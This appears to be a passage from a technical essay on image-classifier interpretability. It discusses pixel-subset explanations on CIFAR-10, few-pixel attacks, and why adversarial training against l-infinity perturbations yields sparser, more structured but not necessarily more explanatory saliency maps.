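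The networks were slightly more confident on the selected CIFAR-10 pixels than on the full images. This can happen even if every pixel has the same amount of influence. Suppose 520 pixels each add 0.1 to a class score and 480 each subtract 0.1, for a total of 4. Keeping any 50 of the pixels that add to the score and setting the other contributions to zero gives a score of 5. The selection removes all the evidence against the class, so a confident answer does not mean that the network normally relies on those 50 pixels more than on the rest.

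The retraining results seem to be better evidence of a real pattern in the data, and they also held when one network design selected the pixels and another learned from them. But the first network's prediction determined which pixels stayed visible in both the training and test images. A new network could therefore score well by inferring that prediction from the positions of the visible pixels alone. Painting all the kept pixels the same colour before retraining would show how much information the positions carry.

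Randomly chosen pixels do not have this problem. The 51.3% accuracy on them shows that a small sample of a CIFAR-10 image contains a lot of information about its class, but much less than the 95.0% suggests. The selected pixels also depended heavily on the network. A second ResNet-18 trained on full images classified only 25.8% of the first one's selections correctly.

Few-pixel attacks are consistent with these results because the two kinds of experiment replace pixels with different colours. Carter and colleagues' networks lost almost no accuracy when about 973 pixels were replaced with a neutral average, which removes evidence without adding much for any other class. Zhong and Liu's ten-pixel attacks made a standard CIFAR-10 network fail almost completely because an attacker picks colours that push strongly towards a wrong class.

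Carter and colleagues' pixels are thus sufficient only when the other pixels have one particular value. A strictly sufficient set would preserve the prediction whatever the other pixels contained, so it would have to be far larger if changing ten pixels can fool the network. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) aim for something closer to this standard, using conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating a model's reliability, to select regions that preserve the prediction regardless of the excluded pixels. Groups of neighbouring pixels worked better than single ones.

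### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

Adversarially trained networks often have more readable saliency maps. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that structures in the image tend to reappear in a robust network's map. A normal network's map barely resembles the image unless one combines the maps of many nearby images.

An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Training against this attacker therefore acts like a penalty on that sum. Suppose two pixels both indicate the class, with a signal of 1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and the classifier needs a total score of 1. The sum is smallest when all the weight is on the first pixel, so a gradient saliency map for that classifier would leave out the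 second pixel even though it also indicates the class.

| Weights | Score | Loss of score, ℓ∞ attack | Loss of score, ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 1 | 1.05ε | 0.74ε |

The ℓ∞ attack does less damage when all the weight is on the stronger pixel, so training against it tends to produce a map with one bright dot, whereas the ℓ2 attack does less damage when the weight is spread over both pixels.

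In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the training set and the network grow while the attack limit shrinks at a suitable rate. In the limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Among these, it selects one that minimises the average ℓ1 size of the gradient plus a measure of complexity.

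The theorem concerns a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual method only for certain loss functions, and it does not cover deep networks. Experiments suggest the effect is more general. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different attack limits and compared pretrained ResNet-50s for ImageNet. Even a small attack limit, which hardly affected accuracy on unperturbed images, reduced the ℓ1 norm of the gradients and left more of their entries below a fixed threshold.

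Counting gradient entries below a fixed threshold can be misleading, because dividing every entry by ten also puts more of them below it. The Hoyer measure of sparsity doesn't depend on scale, and it also rose with the attack limit. For one-hidden-layer networks classifying frogs versus ships, it was about 0.12 after normal training and 0.20 after adversarial training. Few gradient entries in the ImageNet networks were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means most entries are very small.

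Training against ℓ2 attacks made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust and reduced the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but it did not raise the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which fell slightly at higher limits. The sparsity therefore seems to come from the ℓ∞ limit and not from robustness in general.

### More faithful maps or more readable networks

The correlations between predicted and real pixel effects give some reason to think that robust networks have more faithful maps. The standard networks' gradients were useless or misleading about the effect of a new pixel, with correlations of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and −0.17 on ImageNet. Training against ℓ∞ changes raised these to between 0.06 and 0.28. On ImageNet, the correlation for changed pixels also rose, from 0.43 to about 0.64. Each dataset had only one standard network, but these figures compare gradients with the actual effects of changing pixels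 and do not depend on whether the map looks sensible to a person.

Sparsity doesn't seem to explain the improvement. For changed pixels, correlations were higher in the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 changes (0.36 to 0.44) than in the convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ changes (0.07 to 0.25), even though Lunk and colleagues found that ℓ2 training does not make gradients sparser. The two papers tested different networks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Training against Sparse-PGD also made networks robust, but it reversed the correlations.

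A clean map can also appear for a class that isn't in the picture. Lunk and colleagues computed maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird, and the robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the normal network's. Such structure therefore can't be evidence that the network has detected the right object.

Carter and colleagues also found small, meaningless-looking sets of pixels that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified with at least 99% confidence. They show only examples for this network, but these establish that adversarial training does not always prevent overinterpretation.

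The stronger objection is that adversarial training produces a different network. In the two-pixel example, the sparse map accurately describes the classifier with weights of 1 and 0, but it does not show that the second pixel contains no information about the class, and it does not help explain the classifier that uses both pixels. Ilyas and colleagues' recommendation to change the training makes sense for someone who can replace the network and accept some loss of accuracy. It does not help someone who has to explain decisions that a normally trained network has already made, because the robust network's map describes a different classifier.
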